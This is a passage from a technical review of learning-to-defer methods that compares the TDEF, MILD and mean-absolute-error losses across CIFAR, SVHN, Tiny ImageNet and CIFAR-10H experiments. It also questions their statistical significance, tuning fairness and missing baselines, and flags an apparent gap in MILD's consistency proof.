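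With 32 redundant experts, the collapsed system still reached 70.3% accuracy, the same as the best expert, while choosing an expert at random would give about 55%. The network had therefore learned the best constant policy. On the forest data, it reached 87.7%, while the best single expert scored 84.8% on the validation data, so it had apparently also learned to choose between experts.

A more likely cause is that the experts' scores rise above the class scores before the classifier has learned anything. The best redundant expert is right on 70% of images, but each class is the true label on only 10%. If all options start with equal shares, the loss's gradient pushes that expert's score up by an average of 0.019 per image and each class's score down by 0.014. With the two specialists, it pushes class scores down by only 0.003 on average. The specialists are also wrong about every frog, which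 gives the network a pattern it can learn.

Later in training, once an expert has nearly the whole share, $S$ is close to 0 on any image that the expert gets wrong, so those images would barely change the network. The system is then stuck, even though its surrogate loss is far from the minimum. Always using an expert with 70% accuracy gives an average loss of 0.30, while confident choices as accurate as the decoupled system's would give about 0.08. The collapse is therefore compatible with the proof that the loss is consistent, because the proof applies only if training gets close to the minimum.

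This account fits the reported results, but neither study tested it. A test could swap the training settings, using the 2026 network and optimiser with the two specialists and the 2025 ones with the redundant experts. If the collapse still occurred with the same experts, the way they were built would be the cause. If it occurred with the same training settings instead, the 2026 result would be little evidence of how well the loss works with a large pool.

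## What did comparisons find when only the router is trained?

In two-stage training, the router only chooses among predictors that are already trained. This removes the competition between class scores and expert scores that caused problems in large expert pools. In separate comparisons, two newer losses each did better on average than the original 2023 loss. But on Tiny ImageNet, a policy that ignored the images would sometimes have beaten the trained routers.

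### Three losses with similar formulas

TDEF, the first loss for this setting, came in 2023 from Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*. The router gives each expert $j$ a score $s_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into shares $\pi_j$. With $c_j$ as the cost of choosing expert $j$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TDEF}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\log\pi_j$$

If only errors are penalized, each correct expert has a weight of 1 and each wrong expert has a weight of 0, so training raises the shares of the correct experts.

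The variant that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2025 keeps the logarithm but replaces the weight $1-c_j$ with $\sum_{i\neq j}c_i-J+2$. Cortes and colleagues changed the weights again in MILD (Margin-based Imbalanced Learning to Defer) and gave each expert a margin, $\rho_j$:

$$L_{\text{MILD}}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}c_i\Big)\log\sum_{k=1}^{J}\exp\Big(\frac{s_k-s_j}{\rho_j}\Big)$$

When every margin is 1, the logarithm equals $-\log\pi_j$, and the three losses differ only in their weights. These are the weights for experts 1, 2 and 3 on a single image, without fees:

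| Who is right | TDEF | 2025 variant | MILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 only | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Experts 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

The 2025 variant matches TDEF when exactly one expert is right. When two are right, the third has a negative weight, and the loss can fall without limit as that expert's share approaches zero. The variant therefore suits only pools in which at most one expert is right about each image. The guessing experts used by Cortes and colleagues don't meet this condition, and they leave the variant out of their comparison.

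MILD gives some weight to wrong experts. With three experts, if only one is right and all margins are 1, the ideal shares are 50% for the correct expert and 25% for each of the others. With five experts, they are 25% and 18.75%. TDEF's target gives the correct expert 100%. MILD's softer target resembles label smoothing, which can help an ordinary classifier generalise, so MILD could do better than TDEF on images even if its margins had no effect.

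### What the margin does

MILD is meant for pools in which one expert is the best choice for most inputs. Cortes and colleagues argue that a router trained on such a pool tends not to choose the rarely needed specialists when it should, much as a classifier trained mostly on cats tends to mislabel rarer animals.

The margin sets how far ahead an expert's score must be for the loss to be small. With two experts, an image that only expert 1 gets right adds $\log(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)/\rho_1})$ to the loss. To bring this down to 0.1, expert 1's score must lead by about 2.25 if $\rho_1$ is 1, and by 4.5 if $\rho_1$ is 2. The margins are used only during training, and afterwards the router picks the expert with the highest score.

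The idea comes from *Balancing the Scales* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which gave each class its own margin in ordinary classification. In its theory, larger margins reduce the part of the error bound that reflects the model's flexibility, but they raise the training loss because the model has to be more confident. If the margins have a fixed total and the experts' features are of similar size, MILD's version of the bound is lowest when each margin is proportional to the cube root of the number of training examples for that expert. An expert who is best for 90% of images then gets a margin 2.08 times that of an expert who is best for 10%.

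When two scores are nearly equal, the push towards an expert is its weight divided by its margin, so giving the common expert the larger margin weakens the push towards it. Suppose a picture belongs to expert 1's classes with probability 0.6 and to expert 2's with probability 0.4, and each expert is always wrong outside its own classes. If expert 1 has a margin of 2.08 and expert 2 a margin of 1, the pushes are proportional to $0.6/2.08=0.29$ and $0.4/1=0.4$, so training favours expert 2. Expert 1 would need a probability above about 0.675 to be favoured.

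This agrees with the plain-language summary by Cortes and colleagues, which describes MILD as raising the confidence needed to use the dominant model. But it conflicts with their consistency theorem, which states that, for any positive margins, the excess deferral loss is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. In the example, the surrogate loss is lowest when the router picks expert 2, who is wrong 60% of the time, although expert 1 would be wrong only 40%. The excess surrogate loss is then zero, but the excess deferral loss is 0.2.

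The error seems to lie in a step of the proof that changes two experts' scores while keeping a sum of exponentials constant. That step works when every margin is 1, and rescaling the scores extends it to any equal margins, but it fails when the margins differ. The 2025 classification paper avoids the problem in its consistency theorem by using a loss capped at 1, so that a mistake is never penalized more for one class than for another. MILD trains with a logistic loss, which has no cap.

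Unequal margins could still help in practice. A router trained on limited data may choose the common expert too often, and a bias in the other direction could correct that, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

### The first experiments

In 2023, Mao and colleagues paired a very small network, ResNet-4, with one, two or three larger networks as experts. Without fees, system accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.6% for the small network alone to 72.6% with one expert, 75.8% with two and 77.7% with three. On SVHN, it rose from 91.1% to 93.3% with all three. With fees of 0.30 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10, three experts raised accuracy only to 72.4%.

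They knew of no earlier method to compare with. Their results table also omits the larger networks' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the router did better than sending every image to the largest network.

The 2025 comparison used the 30/30/40 specialists, who are always wrong outside their own classes. System accuracy therefore equals the share of images sent to the right expert. The last column below shows the accuracy of always choosing the expert whose classes include the most test images, calculated from the class frequencies.

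| Dataset | 2023 loss (%) | 2025 variant (%) | Constant policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92 ± 0.14 | 93.34 ± 0.18 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99 ± 0.19 | 68.70 ± 0.23 | 40.0 |
| SVHN | 96.30 ± 0.06 | 96.47 ± 0.08 | 42.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81 ± 0.17 | 46.62 ± 0.24 | 40.0 |

Exactly one expert is right about each image, so both losses equal the negative logarithm of that expert's share. The variant still leads on every dataset by 0.17 to 0.81 points, in each case more than twice the larger of the two standard deviations. Something other than the formula probably differed between the two sets of runs. Mao and colleagues claim only that the variant matches the earlier loss, not that it is better on these datasets.

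The Tiny ImageNet result is also lower than with joint training, where the same two 30% specialists and a learned classifier reached about 51%. Replacing the classifier with a perfect expert on the remaining 40% of classes should have made the task easier. The result may be lower because the two-stage router learns only which of three groups each training image belongs to, while the jointly trained network also learns from 200 labels. The groups follow the order of the class list, so one group can contain objects that look nothing alike.

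### Synthetic specialists and class groups

Cortes and colleagues compared MILD with TDEF in the three set-ups described earlier, training a ResNet-18 router for 200 passes in each. The table gives error rates in percent for synthetic experts without fees. The last column, which the paper doesn't report, follows from the paper's definition of expert 1 and the digit frequencies in SVHN.

| Domain shares | Dataset | TDEF | MILD | Always expert 1 |
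|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | CIFAR-10 | 5.20 | 4.03 | 27.00 |
| 70/20/10 | CIFAR-100 | 23.99 | 22.72 | 29.70 |
| 70/20/10 | SVHN | 4.68 | 2.54 | 18.23 |
| 70/20/10 | Tiny ImageNet | 34.88 | 33.65 | 29.85 |
| 50/20/20/10 | CIFAR-10 | 9.24 | 8.47 | 45.00 |
| 50/20/20/10 | CIFAR-100 | 29.82 | 28.99 | 49.50 |
| 50/20/20/10 | SVHN | 6.04 | 3.42 | 33.31 |
| 50/20/20/10 | Tiny ImageNet | 52.87 | 50.72 | 49.75 |
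| 40/20/20/10/10 | CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 9.03 | 54.00 |
| 40/20/20/10/10 | CIFAR-100 | 32.15 | 31.28 | 59.40 |
| 40/20/20/10/10 | SVHN | 6.84 | 3.53 | 42.03 |
| 40/20/20/10/10 | Tiny ImageNet | 58.57 | 56.56 | 59.70 |

MILD has a lower error rate than TDEF in all twelve rows. Its largest gains are on SVHN, where it makes 43% to 48% fewer errors. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it makes 3% to 5% fewer.

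The experts divide all the classes among themselves and never err on their own, so the router only has to name the group that an image's class belongs to. If the router picks the wrong group, the expert guesses and is wrong with probability $1-1/n$. With $m$ as the misrouted share of images, the expected error rate is

$$\text{error rate}=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)m$$

On CIFAR-10 with the 70/20/10 experts, TDEF therefore sent about 5.8% of images to the wrong expert (5.20% error), and MILD sent about 4.5% (4.03% error). A router that confuses a cat with a dog still picks the right expert, because expert 1 can classify both.

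An ordinary classifier could do the same job by predicting the class and looking up the expert who is accurate on it. The network with 96.2% accuracy that Mozannar and Sontag decided not to use would misroute at most 3.8% of images this way, for an error rate of at most 3.4%. That would be lower than MILD's, although the networks and training differ. But that network would be wrong on only 3.8% of images by itself, so the experts would add little.

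MILD's lead is not clearly largest when one expert dominates, although it should be if MILD works by correcting imbalance. From the 70/20/10 set-up to the most even one, its lead over TDEF grows from 2.1 to 3.3 points on SVHN and from 1.2 to 2.0 on Tiny ImageNet. It shrinks from 1.3 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100 and has no steady trend on CIFAR-10. The number of experts changes along with the imbalance, so the pattern is hard to interpret. A set-up with equal domain shares would show whether MILD keeps its lead when there is no imbalance to correct.

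### When ignoring the image works better

MILD and TDEF both clearly beat the constant policy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On Tiny ImageNet with the 70/20/10 experts, the constant policy of always choosing expert 1 has an error rate of 29.85%, lower than MILD's 33.65% and TDEF's 34.88%. With the 50/20/20/10 experts, its error rate is also lower, by about 1 point compared with MILD and 3 points compared with TDEF. With five experts, MILD beats the constant policy by 3.1 points and TDEF beats it by 1.1.

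A router that had learned only the domain shares would always choose expert 1. The trained routers did worse, probably because they overfitted the training images and made confident predictions from distinctions that didn't carry over to new images.

MILD's usage ratios almost match the domain shares in the 70/20/10 set-up, which makes this failure look like a success. Matching ratios are ideal only if the router recognises every group. Suppose an image has a 50% chance of belonging to expert 1's group, 30% to expert 2's and 20% to expert 3's. Expert 1 is the best choice, so a router that sees many such images should send more than 70% of all images to expert 1. On CIFAR-100, both methods sent over 80% of the images to expert 1, which may have been a sensible response to uncertainty.

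MILD is designed to discourage heavy use of the dominant expert. On Tiny ImageNet with the 70/20/10 experts, sending every image to that expert would have lowered MILD's error rate by 3.8 points.

### Synthetic specialists with fees

When each expert's domain share is added as a fee, MILD again has the lower loss in all twelve comparisons:

| Dataset | 70/20/10: TDEF | MILD | 50/20/20/10: TDEF | MILD | 40/20/20/10/10: TDEF | MILD |
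|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.595 | 0.578 | 0.442 | 0.424 | 0.368 | 0.351 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.669 | 0.651 | 0.605 | 0.586 |
| SVHN | 0.629 | 0.617 | 0.427 | 0.415 | 0.341 | 0.329 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.848 | 0.817 |

Both methods beat every constant policy, including on Tiny ImageNet, where the best constant policy has a loss of 0.9955, but they still misclassified most Tiny ImageNet images with the 70/20/10 experts. The usage ratios imply average fees of 0.194 for MILD and 0.203 for TDEF. The rest of the loss comes from errors, so MILD was wrong on about 67% of images and TDEF on 68%. A mistake by expert 1 gives a loss of 1.7, and TDEF sent that expert only 4.6% of the images and MILD only 8.5%, although it can label 70% of all images correctly.

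Cortes and colleagues attribute MILD's advantage to moving images from the expensive expert 1 to cheaper experts. But MILD used expert 1 less than TDEF did in only five of the twelve comparisons. In the 70/20/10 set-up, where expert 1 is most expensive, MILD used it more than TDEF did on three of the four datasets. MILD's lower loss must therefore often come from matching images to experts better.

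### Trained networks as experts

Cortes and colleagues repeated the comparison with their trained-network specialists on every dataset except Tiny ImageNet. The first two result columns give error rates in percent, and the next two give the loss with fees.

| Domain shares | Dataset | TDEF, errors | MILD, errors | TDEF, with fees | MILD, with fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | CIFAR-10 | 11.70 | 10.60 | 0.541 | 0.524 |
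| 70/20/10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.68 | 42.65 | 0.927 | 0.894 |
| 70/20/10 | SVHN | 7.52 | 5.79 | 0.326 | 0.320 |
| 50/20/20/10 | CIFAR-10 | 14.80 | 13.39 | 0.454 | 0.443 |
| 50/20/20/10 | CIFAR-100 | 46.20 | 43.75 | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| 50/20/20/10 | SVHN | 8.31 | 6.34 | 0.297 | 0.280 |
| 40/20/20/10/10 | CIFAR-10 | 15.54 | 15.07 | 0.412 | 0.402 |
| 40/20/20/10/10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.54 | 44.19 | 0.778 | 0.764 |
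| 40/20/20/10/10 | SVHN | 8.86 | 7.07 | 0.284 | 0.268 |

MILD is ahead in all eighteen comparisons. When there are no fees, its error rate is 0.5 to 2.5 points lower. This is evidence that its lead doesn't depend on experts being perfect within their domains.

Identifying the right group no longer guarantees a correct answer, because these networks make mistakes on their own classes. It may also be unnecessary, because some of the networks do well on other classes. In the 70/20/10 set-up on SVHN, expert 3 trained on all the images of one digit and only about 700 images of the other nine. With fees, TDEF sent 86% of the test images to this expert, and the system was still right about 80% of the time. Expert 3 must therefore have been right on at least 76% of the images it received. Most of those images showed digits outside its domain, on which a synthetic expert would have been right a tenth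 of the time.

Losses with fees are low on SVHN because a low-fee network can classify most of the images. MILD's loss is 0.320, far below the 0.593 that a perfect router would have with synthetic specialists.

The paper doesn't give each network's individual accuracy, so the constant policy's accuracy can't be calculated. On CIFAR-100, a single general network might do as well as the whole team. MILD's best system was right on 57.4% of the images, while the weaker network in Soen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment was right on about 60.6%, though it was trained in a different set-up.

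### A puzzle in the severe-imbalance results

Cortes and colleagues present another image test as a case where TDEF fails. It has no fees and uses the lopsided pair of experts, which they describe as networks trained on 90% and 10% of the classes.

| Dataset | TDEF, error rate (%) | MILD, error rate (%) | TDEF, sent to expert 2 (%) | MILD, sent to expert 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.10 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 9.48 |
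| CIFAR-100 | 8.81 | 1.92 | 1.59 | 8.44 |
| SVHN | 7.82 | 0.86 | 2.45 | 9.95 |

MILD's lead is about 7 points on each dataset, much larger than in the other image tests. But the error rates are hard to reconcile with the description of the experts. MILD was wrong on 42.65% of CIFAR-100 images with three trained networks, but on only 1.92% here. Since it sent 91.56% of the images to expert 1, that network would have to be right on at least 97.9% of them. The best CIFAR-100 network that Mozannar and Sontag cited in 2020 had an accuracy of 93.8%.

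Perhaps the experts were synthetic. Always choosing a perfect 90% specialist would give error rates of 9.0% on CIFAR-10 and 9.9% on CIFAR-100, slightly above TDEF's results. MILD's result on CIFAR-100 would still be surprising, because it would mean that MILD misrouted only 1.9% of the images, compared with 22.9% in the 70/20/10 set-up.

The SVHN results don't fit this explanation either. The digit 9 makes up 6.1% of the test images, but MILD sent 9.95% of the images to expert 2. At least 3.8% of the images would have gone to an expert who could only guess, giving an error rate of at least 3.4%, four times the reported rate. The numbers would fit synthetic experts if all ten digits were equally common, but they aren't in the official test set.

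So either the table or the description of the experiment seems to be wrong or incomplete. Until that is resolved, the table is weak evidence that TDEF breaks down under severe imbalance, even though it shows the largest effect.

### Images as a controlled proxy

Cortes and colleagues present their image classification datasets as "controlled proxies" in which the imbalance between experts exactly mirrors the imbalance between groups of classes, not as a realistic use of MILD. This lets them study the router separately from the messier question of what each expert knows. The argument has some force because, with synthetic specialists, the right expert for every image is known, so every routing mistake can be identified.

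In the synthetic image tests, an expert's skill depends entirely on the label, so without fees the router faces an ordinary classification problem with three to five unequal groups. Standard remedies for imbalanced classes were designed for such problems. Cortes and colleagues argue that these remedies don't apply to deferral because an expert's skill may have nothing to do with the label, but that reason doesn't hold in these tests. The image experiments include neither the standard remedies nor MILD with equal margins, so they can't separate the effect of the margins from that of the softer weights.

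To test a case where skill doesn't follow the label, Cortes and colleagues routed mathematics and history questions among three Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. With fees, TDEF sent every question to the smallest model and had a loss of 0.928, while MILD had a loss of 0.813. MILD with equal margins had a loss of 0.884, so about three fifths of MILD's lead came from the margins and the rest from its other differences from TDEF.

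## When does a lower error rate show that one method is better?

In the joint-training comparison on CIFAR-10, the mean-absolute-error loss reached 92.21% system accuracy and the one-versus-all loss reached 91.85%. The 0.36-point gap could come from the losses themselves, random variation in training, the choice of test images, or settings that suited one loss better.

### Luck in training and luck in testing

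Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so the same loss produces a slightly different system each time. Mao and colleagues trained five systems with each loss. The standard deviation of the five accuracies was 0.18 points for the mean-absolute-error loss and 0.08 for one-versus-all, which gives the gap between the two averages a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18^2}{5}+\frac{0.08^2}{5}}\approx0.09\text{ points}$$

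The gap is four times as large, so it would very probably reappear if someone retrained all the systems and tested them on the same images. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A measured standard deviation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.23.

The spread over runs says nothing about the choice of test images, because every run used the same 10,000. A system that errs on 8% of all such images will err on somewhat more or fewer than 800 of any particular 10,000. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

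$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0027$$

or 0.27 points. If each loss had its own random test set, the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt2$ times that, or 0.38 points, which is slightly more than the gap itself.

That figure is too pessimistic, because both losses were tested on the same images, and unusually hard images would raise both error rates. Only the images that one system gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the gap. The system trained with the mean-absolute-error loss gets 36 more images right. If the two systems differ in this way on 100 images, it is right on 68 of them and the other system on 32. If the losses were equally good, each of the 100 would be like a coin toss, and the difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{100}=10$ images, so a difference of 36 would be strong evidence that one loss is better. But if the systems differ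 on 600 images, split 318 to 282, the standard error is about 24 images, and the same difference could easily be chance.

McNemar's test makes this comparison, but it requires the number of images on which the systems differ, which the published tables don't include. We can still calculate how few images two systems would have to differ on for a lead to pass the usual 5% threshold. The table shows the result for the mean-absolute-error loss and its closest rival on each dataset, assuming 10,000 test images for Tiny ImageNet.

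| Dataset | Lead (points) | Standard error over runs | Share of errors the two systems must have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 92% |
| SVHN | 0.17 | 0.06 | 76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.33 | 98% |

These requirements are hard to meet for systems that send such different shares of the images to the experts. They apply to one pair of systems, and averaging each image's results over the five runs would make the test somewhat less strict. On Tiny ImageNet, the lead is smaller than its standard error over runs, so chance variation in training alone could explain it.

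Many of MILD's leads over TDEF are much more reliable. On SVHN with the 70/20/10 synthetic experts and no fees, MILD's error rate is 2.14 points lower, and the standard error from the choice of images is 0.16 points even without pairing. By the same cautious calculation, MILD's lead exceeds two standard errors in eight of the twelve comparisons without fees. MILD wins all twelve, but these wins aren't independent because the three set-ups reuse the same four test sets.

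A lead that isn't due to chance may still have nothing to do with the loss function. In the two-stage comparison by Mao and colleagues, the two losses had the same formula, but the newer one led by 0.81 points on Tiny ImageNet. That lead is about six standard errors over runs and larger than any in the table above.

### Who got tuned?

MILD has a margin for each expert, which Cortes and colleagues chose using validation data, while TDEF has no margins to choose. For the 70/20/10 set-up, the theory suggests margins of about 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24, if the experts' features are of similar size. They searched from 5 below to 5 above these figures, in steps of 1. Margins must be positive, which leaves six values for each expert, or 216 combinations for three experts and 7,776 for five.

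Cortes and colleagues call this range a small neighbourhood, although it extends to more than ten times the suggested margins. They report that the results hardly change within it, and their test with language models supports this. MILD's loss there was 0.822 with the suggested margins and 0.813 after tuning, compared with 0.928 for TDEF, so tuning explains little of the lead in that test. They report no such check for images, where many of the leads are only about one percentage point.

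Giving both methods the same settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Cortes and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay for MILD and TDEF. Weight decay discourages large weights in the network, and with the Adam optimiser it is usually implemented as a penalty added to the loss. When one of five experts is right, the coefficients of the terms in MILD's loss add up to 16, while those in TDEF's add up to 1. The same penalty would then have much less effect on MILD. A fairer test would try the same number of settings for each method, including different learning rates and amounts of weight decay for TDEF.

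Earlier work by Mozannar and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They trained seven methods with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs, and kept the version of each that did best on validation data. But they tuned an additional setting for only two methods, their own loss and a weighted form of the shared softmax.

### Which rivals were missing?

TDEF is MILD's only rival in the image experiments. Cortes and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out methods based on confidence:

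- Confidence thresholds suit a choice between answering and passing on, and it is unclear how to set them for several experts with different skills and costs.
- A cascade, which consults experts one after another until one is confident enough, depends on their order and assumes a fixed ranking of strength. It also ignores costs that vary from one input to another.
- Confidence methods are suboptimal even when the only alternative is to refuse, and learned deferral has outperformed them.
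- None of these methods deals with imbalance between experts.

The objection to cascades applies to these experiments, since a truck specialist and a horse-and-ship specialist have no natural order. The point about varying costs matters less, because each expert's cost was the same for every image.

The difficulty with thresholds is avoidable. A network can estimate each expert's chance of being right, $\hat\alpha_j(x)$, and the router can then choose the expert with the lowest value of

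$$1-\hat\alpha_j(x)+\beta_j$$

where $\beta_j$ is the fee. Suppose the estimates for three experts are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3, and the fees are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected costs are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.8, so the second expert should answer. This is the ideal rule with estimates in place of the true probabilities, and it needs neither an order nor thresholds. It might do badly on rare specialists, but an experiment would be the way to find out.

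Earlier wins over confidence methods are also a weak reason to omit them. On clean data, Soen and colleagues found that confidence thresholding performed about as well as a one-expert version of TDEF. TDEF also may not be the strongest method to compare against. In the test with language models, Cortes and colleagues included LDAM, an older loss for imbalanced classes. With fees, LDAM's loss was 0.915 and TDEF's was 0.928, a difference within the noise. MILD beat both, but the image experiments didn't include LDAM.

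### How strong was the classifier?

Deferral can only correct an image that the classifier gets wrong and some expert gets right. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened their CIFAR-10 classifier, which had 90.47% accuracy when 96.2% was attainable.

Suppose two perfect specialists know 60% of the classes, and the classifier's errors are spread evenly over all classes. Deferral could then raise accuracy by at most 5.7 points with the weaker classifier and 2.3 with the stronger one. If one method achieved 80% of the possible gain and another 60%, they would differ by 1.1 points with the weaker classifier but only 0.5 with the stronger one. Detecting the smaller difference would take more test images or a paired test.

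Later systems look weak next to ordinary networks from 2020. The first row below, from Mozannar and Sontag, shows two networks that work without any expert. The other rows show the most accurate joint system in the 2025 comparison and MILD with the 70/20/10 synthetic experts.

| System | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no experts | 96.2 | 79.3 |
| Mean-absolute-error loss, two experts | 92.2 | 65.4 |
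| MILD, three experts | 96.0 | 77.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the joint system was 14 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, even though its experts never err on 60% of the classes. Part of the difference may come from data augmentation (training on shifted and flipped copies of the images), which the ordinary networks used but Mao and colleagues don't mention in their set-up. The best CIFAR-100 network of that time reached 93.8% accuracy, and the experts in these experiments would add little to a classifier that good.

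A comparison between weak systems can still be informative if a better network wouldn't change their order, but sometimes it might. Suppose router A leaves 80% of the images to the classifier and router B leaves 30%. With either router, the classifier gets 4% of its images wrong. The answers on deferred images are wrong 4% of the time with A and 3.8% with B, so the overall error rate is 4.0% for A and 3.9% for B. If a better classifier makes half as many errors and nothing else changes, A's error rate falls to 2.4% and B's only to 3.3%. In practice, a better network would also improve the routing, so the outcome is hard to predict.

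Similarly, a lead measured with little training data is a poor guide to the lead with plentiful data. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, joint training beat the confidence method by 7.8 points, but with the full training set its lead averaged about 1 point.

Mozannar and Sontag point out that in their experiment on chest X-rays with simulated experts, a flexible enough network with enough data could label every image correctly and would never need to defer, because the labels depend only on what radiologists can see in the X-ray. They therefore hid the left part of every X-ray from the network, in both training and testing. All the methods became less accurate, but their own kept its lead. When they instead erased random rectangles only during testing, its lead shrank on one of two performance measures as the rectangles grew. The methods ranked in the same order after both changes, which is some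 evidence that rankings can be more stable than the sizes of the leads.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Mozannar and colleagues published a shared repository in 2023, with code for existing methods and a collection of datasets. They repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data into training, validation and test images, so the spread over their runs reflects some of the luck in choosing test images as well as the luck in training. They also plotted the accuracy of the classifier alone and the expert alone in several comparisons, and showed how accuracy changes with coverage.

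The 2025 and 2026 comparisons of joint losses used different networks, experts and training settings from the original tests. Montreuil and colleagues had changed all three when they found that the mean-absolute-error loss collapsed, so their result is a new test of the loss rather than a replication.

Soen and colleagues come closer to an independent check of the 2023 two-stage loss, although they used only one expert and were also promoting a new method. Their code is public, and they trained each system 11 times. They used ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and several sets of small medical images. They tested the methods on clean data and on three altered versions: one with wrong labels in some classes, one with few examples of most classes, and one in which the expert was a specialist.

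On clean data, the methods performed similarly. On the altered data, their order depended on the dataset, so testing on only one could have led to a different choice of best method. A router that predicts whether the classifier or the expert is more likely to be right beat the new density-ratio method on CIFAR-100 when most classes had few examples. It also won on skin images with a specialist expert, but failed badly on tissue images with a specialist. The two-stage loss did well on the tissue images at low deferral rates but fell behind at rates above about 30%.

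*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a way to accumulate such comparisons in statistical simulation studies, where researchers often test a new method on artificial data they designed themselves. A field would maintain one public benchmark. Anyone who added a new way of generating data would run all the openly available methods on it, and the field could agree to retire outdated parts.

Synthetic experts would suit this approach well, because a short program and a random seed reproduce their answers exactly. Anyone who introduced a new kind of expert would test every published loss with it, and anyone who introduced a new loss would test it with every kind of expert. The mean-absolute-error loss would then have been tested with redundant experts either before its publication or, when those experts were introduced, under its original training settings.

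### What should a results table include?

A convincing comparison needs at least the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The classifier alone, trained in the ordinary way | Deferral may not improve on it |
| Each expert alone | A constant policy can beat a trained router, as it did on Tiny ImageNet |
| A perfect router | It shows how much room for improvement there is |
| Random deferral with the same ratios | It shows how much the router gains by choosing the right images |
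| Several deferral rates or fees | The best method at one rate may not be the best at another |
| The settings tried for each method | Extra tuning can create a lead |
| The result for every test image | Paired tests require it |

On CIFAR-10, the system trained with the mean-absolute-error loss kept 39% of the images for the classifier and divided the rest between two experts who are each right on 30% of all images. If the classifier were right on 90% of all images, deferring at random in the same proportions would give an accuracy of about 53%. The system reached 92%, so it was clearly sending images to suitable experts.

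The last row of the table would also provide the data for several other rows. For each test image and training run, a file could list the true label, the classifier's answer, every expert's answer and the router's scores. Five runs on CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 lines per method. Anyone could use that file to calculate the accuracy of each predictor alone, the perfect router's loss and the effect of a different fee on the same choices. They could also move the router's cut-off to obtain other deferral rates, and count the images on which two methods differ.

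## Do the results hold when the expert's answers come from people?

Most of the comparisons so far used rules or neural networks as experts. A few studies have tested the same methods on answers that people gave in advance, usually from the CIFAR-10H dataset. In the most detailed comparison, the methods rank in nearly the same order as with synthetic experts, but the gaps between them are much smaller. Many of the "human" answers in these studies are partly simulated.

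### About fifty labels per image

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected CIFAR-10H to train classifiers that are unsure about the same images as people. They asked 2,571 online workers to label 200 CIFAR-10 test images each, 20 from every class. Every 20 trials, workers saw an obvious image as an attention check. They dropped the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. The other 2,557 supplied 511,400 labels, about 51 for each of the 10,000 test images. A session took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50.

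They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of clearly different things, but at 32 × 32 pixels a cat can look like a dog. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports that the workers still averaged 94.87% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.28 percentage points.

### An average annotator, not a person

A deferral experiment needs the expert's answer for every image, but each worker labelled only 2% of them. Mozannar and Sontag therefore simulated an expert by randomly drawing one of the workers' labels for each image. If 40 of 50 workers labelled an image "cat", the simulated expert answers "cat" with probability 0.8.

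Unlike most synthetic experts, this one tends to make mistakes on images that people find hard. But it merges all the workers into one. If $\alpha_w(x)$ is worker $w$'s chance of being right about image $x$, and there are $W$ workers, the sampled expert's chance is approximately the average:

$$\bar\alpha(x)=\frac1W\sum_{w=1}^{W}\alpha_w(x)$$

Suppose half the workers always recognise a deer from behind and the other half never do. The sampled expert then labels about half of these pictures correctly, at random. A router given the workers' identities could defer only to the workers who recognise the deer, but this isn't possible with the sampled expert.

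The workers differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.28 points, whereas equally accurate workers labelling 200 images each would show a standard deviation of about 1.6 points by chance. Since nobody can score above 100%, the spread probably comes mostly from a minority who did much worse than the rest. The sampled expert's accuracy, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 0.18 points over 100 simulations.

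Drawing several experts from the same labels doesn't restore the differences. They would all have the same chance of being right about any given image, so it wouldn't matter which one the router chose.

In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) showed that a router can defer badly when it models only the average expert. They simulated three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a group of inputs on which the classifier could only guess. The router followed the same rule whichever expert was available, so it deferred too often to the worst expert and too rarely to the best. Another router, which also received a sample of the current expert's past answers, never deferred to the worst expert and sent the best expert every input in the difficult group.

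They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, using samples of 50 images. Knowing the individual expert helped less as the experts' strengths became more alike. All these experts were synthetic, but the test could be repeated with human answers from CIFAR-10H. The copy distributed with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, includes an ID for the worker who gave each label. A router could learn about a worker from 50 of their answers and be tested on the other 150.

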